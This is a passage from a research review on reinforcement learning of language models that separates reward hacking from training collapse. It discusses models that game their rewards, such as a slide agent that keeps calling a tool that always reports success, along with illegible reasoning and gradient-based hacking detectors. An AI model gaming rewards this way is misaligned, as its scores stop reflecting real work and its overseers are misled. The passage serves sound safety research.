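Reward hacking and an optimisation failure can occur one after the other. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a 30-billion-parameter model through successive rounds of training. By the fourth round, the model showed the usual pattern of reward hacking, as its internal reward had risen from 0.24 to 0.66 while its scores on external agent tasks had collapsed.

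In the fifth round, entropy crashed within four steps. At step 20, one very large update moved the policy far from where it had started the round. The model then stopped learning. From step 21 to step 70, all four rollouts for a prompt were nearly identical, and the gradient norm was about 0.003, compared with 0.15 before the crash.

Reward hacking may have caused the breakdown by leaving the policy with too little variety, but the order of events alone does not prove this. Running the fifth round from a checkpoint saved before the hacking began would help test it. Neither "reward hacking" nor "collapse" describes the whole run, since the reward was at fault in the fourth round and the optimiser had probably failed by the fifth.

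In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent that builds slide presentations lost its variety while its reward improved. One of its tools reviewed the slides and always reported success without changing anything. Later in training, the agent called only this tool. The average reward rose from about −1 towards 0, so doing nothing useful now scored higher than trying and failing. The paper attributes the lost variety to reward hacking, and the rising reward supports this. The proposed remedy, penalizing calls that change nothing, still needs to be tested.

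### Unreadable reasoning with correct answers

Nonsense in a model's reasoning does not always mean its performance has collapsed. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 and several other models wrote reasoning that was hard or impossible to follow, yet answered many questions correctly. A later rerun, *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, traced much of the R1 result to the company that hosted the model.

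Both experiments gave R1 100 difficult science questions, sampled three answers to each, and had GPT-4o score the reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text:

| Host | Mean illegibility score | Responses scoring 7 or more (percent) | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original) | 4.31 | 20.3 | 36.6 |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.28 | 0 | 40.5 |

About 70 percent of the least legible original responses led to wrong answers. On the questions where the original reasoning was worst, 78 percent of answers were wrong with the first host and 48 percent with the second. The nonsense therefore probably came from a faulty deployment, and it did not help the model more than legible reasoning did. Jose largely accepted the criticism, but argued that unreadable text could still help a model somewhat, even if readable text would help more. Gibberish in a training run could likewise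 come from the sampling software, which is worth checking before blaming the optimiser or the reward.

Deployment faults do not explain all unreadable reasoning. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* who had worked on o3's transcripts attributes most of the repeated words to later safety training, and says that words had already drifted from their usual meanings before that. Others think the repetition is a by-product of poorly constrained training. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that, among 12 models, the best performers produced some of the least legible reasoning.

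A model that writes unreadable reasoning but still does the task hasn't collapsed. If its answers are correct, it hasn't hacked a reward for correct answers either. But if the designers also wanted readable reasoning, the reward left out something they cared about. Whether this counts as reward hacking then depends on whether unreadable text earned more reward than readable text or was just not penalized.

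The post tests this on abbreviations in the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalised length. Shortening "Dog" to "Dg" turns one token into two, and one abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when written in full words. These abbreviations therefore didn't reduce the length penalty, and the post suggests that the model was imitating human notes.

Reasoning can also drift because the answer does not depend on it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts the reasoning short and measures how much the model's answers change. On some tasks the answers hardly changed, even though training had raised accuracy. An outcome reward does little to keep such reasoning useful or readable. Readability is also hard to judge, as *What counts as illegible reasoning?* points out in discussing the limits of AI judges.

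### Whether collapse is a form of reward misspecification

Some researchers attribute collapse to the reward. Cui, Yan and colleagues, for example, traced it to the teacher model, which scored loops highly. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* says that training moves towards a "pathological minimum" when length rewards interact badly with GRPO's normalisation. On this view, a collapsed run shows which outputs the reward actually favoured.

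The optimiser follows the normalised advantages instead of the raw reward, so someone who counts normalisation as part of the reward could classify many collapses as misspecification. But this makes the term less useful, because it would then cover both optimiser faults and grading faults, which need different repairs.

The opposing view is that collapse is a separate fault from reward hacking. Deng and colleagues observed that the reward often deteriorates before the final collapse, and interpret this as an optimisation problem. Their regulariser prevented the collapse without changing the correctness reward. A wrong diagnosis can also introduce a new failure, because a common response to unstable training is to add rewards for intermediate steps, which Deng and colleagues warn can create new opportunities for reward hacking.

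The evidence suggests that collapse and reward hacking are separate faults that sometimes occur together. Replacing the sampler while keeping the same reward prevented one collapse, and a run by Tan and colleagues did not collapse when they repeated it with the same seeds. A misspecified reward cannot explain either result. However, an optimisation fault cannot explain why a policy's score from a judge keeps rising as its answers get worse.

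Papers sometimes use the two terms loosely, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. *ETR* (2026) describes a GRPO baseline whose responses grew past 5,000 tokens as "reward hacking via length", and its later loss of accuracy as "policy collapse". The paper suggests that the model wrote more to improve its chance of reaching a correct answer. If so, the extra length was an inefficient way of doing the task. Calling it reward hacking would require evidence that length earned reward without improving the answers.

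### Signatures of hacking in the weights and gradients

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that hacking is itself partly a problem of optimisation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer. For each weight matrix *W*, they broke the total change since the start of training into separate directions:

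$$\Delta W_t=W_t-W_0=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here *σ*ᵢ is the size of component *i*, and *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are its output and input directions. In a clean run, the largest component's output directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity in some layers fell below 0.1.

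They then restricted the updates to between one and ten directions learned from brief training on clean data. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward near 0.9 within about 50 steps, but its true reward fell from a peak of 0.505 to zero after two passes through the data. With five of the learned directions, the true reward peaked at 0.530 and was still 0.529 after two passes. Gradient regularisation, which had worked well against the flawed judge, only delayed the fall to zero here.

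The result is promising, but the team calls it preliminary. Between the two checkpoints, the ordinary run began to exploit the leaked answers, so the rotation may just reflect a change in what the model was learning. A run that switches to a different legitimate task at step 50 would test this. The restriction also leaves the policy little room to change, so restricting another run to the same number of random directions would show whether the trusted ones matter.

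Collapsing runs show a related but different pattern in their weight updates. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that successful reinforcement learning barely rotates the dominant directions of the pretrained weights. *GCPO* (2026) reports that validation accuracy often declines after updates temporarily overlap more with these directions. Deliberately increasing the overlap lowered accuracy, and a larger increase lowered it further, so the overlap itself can reduce accuracy.

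*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's internal activations instead of its weights. Successful training mostly changed the activations in directions where the original model's activations varied little. Changes in the high-variance directions accompanied falling performance and collapse. Removing those directions from the gradients kept training stable for 2,000 steps.

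It is not yet known whether collapse and reward hacking share a signature. In their hacking study, Deng, Huang and colleagues compare the direction of the weight change with its own earlier direction, whereas the collapse studies compare it with the original model's dominant directions. The weight change could rotate without moving into those dominant directions. The hacking study also does not include a collapsed run. Applying both measurements to the flawed-judge runs and to the asynchronous runs by Song and colleagues would allow a direct comparison.

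The gradient norm is a poor way to tell a collapse from reward hacking. It rose when Ackermann and colleagues' policy began to exploit the judge, and it surged when the search agents collapsed. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a wrong answer could lie in a flat region of the reward, where a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, use more detailed information from the gradient. They compute the gradient that would make each response more likely, compress it, and sort the results into two clusters. A strong language model inspects 16 examples from each cluster and labels the cluster as hacking or not. On programming and logic problems, the method's F1 score for detecting hacking was around 80 percent, whereas a monitor that read the reasoning scored only about 10 percent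 on programming. However, the method has no separate cluster for collapsed outputs, so gibberish might form one cluster and leave honest and hacking responses together in the other.

### Counting collapsed runs

Common measures of hacking handle collapsed outputs in different ways. Wang, Pham and colleagues label mathematics responses by replacing the correct answer leaked in the prompt with a wrong one. A response counts as hacking if it is correct with the original prompt but wrong with the altered one, and as clean if it is correct with both. Gibberish is wrong with both, so it fits neither category.

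*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures two rates in models that read images. The reward hacking rate is the share of all outputs that a larger model judges to be hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counted only among outputs that earn more reward than the model's output did before reinforcement learning. If the judge flags 40 of 100 outputs, the first rate is 40 percent. If 50 of those 100 earned more than before and the judge flagged 30 of the 50, the second is 60 percent. The second rate excludes gibberish that earns less than before, but such gibberish could still inflate the first if the judge mistakes it for hacking.

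The same problem arises when researchers count whole runs. Suppose that three of ten runs hack the reward, two collapse, and five do neither:

| Treatment of the two collapsed runs | Calculation | Reported hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as hacking | 5 of 10 | 50 percent |
| Kept in the total but not counted as hacking | 3 of 10 | 30 percent |
| Left out | 3 of 8 | 37.5 percent |

The 30 percent figure is the share of runs observed to hack. Some of the other 70 percent might also have hacked if they had not collapsed before finding a loophole. The 37.5 percent figure estimates how often runs would hack if none collapsed, but only if the collapsed runs would have hacked as often as the others. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent. Chance adds more uncertainty because there were only ten runs, and the 95 percent interval for three in ten is about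 7 to 65 percent.

Including collapsed runs in the hacking rate can make an unstable method look safe. Suppose that six of ten ordinary runs hack the reward. With a new method, five of ten runs collapse early, and three of the other five hack the reward. The hacking rate over all runs falls from 60 to 30 percent, but it is still 60 percent among the runs that did not collapse.

Leaving collapsed runs out of a count of reward hacking can be equally misleading if hacking caused the collapse. Such a count would omit the 30-billion-parameter model that hacked its reward before breaking down. A study of hacking should therefore report hacked, collapsed and clean runs separately, and state which came first in any run with both hacking and collapse.
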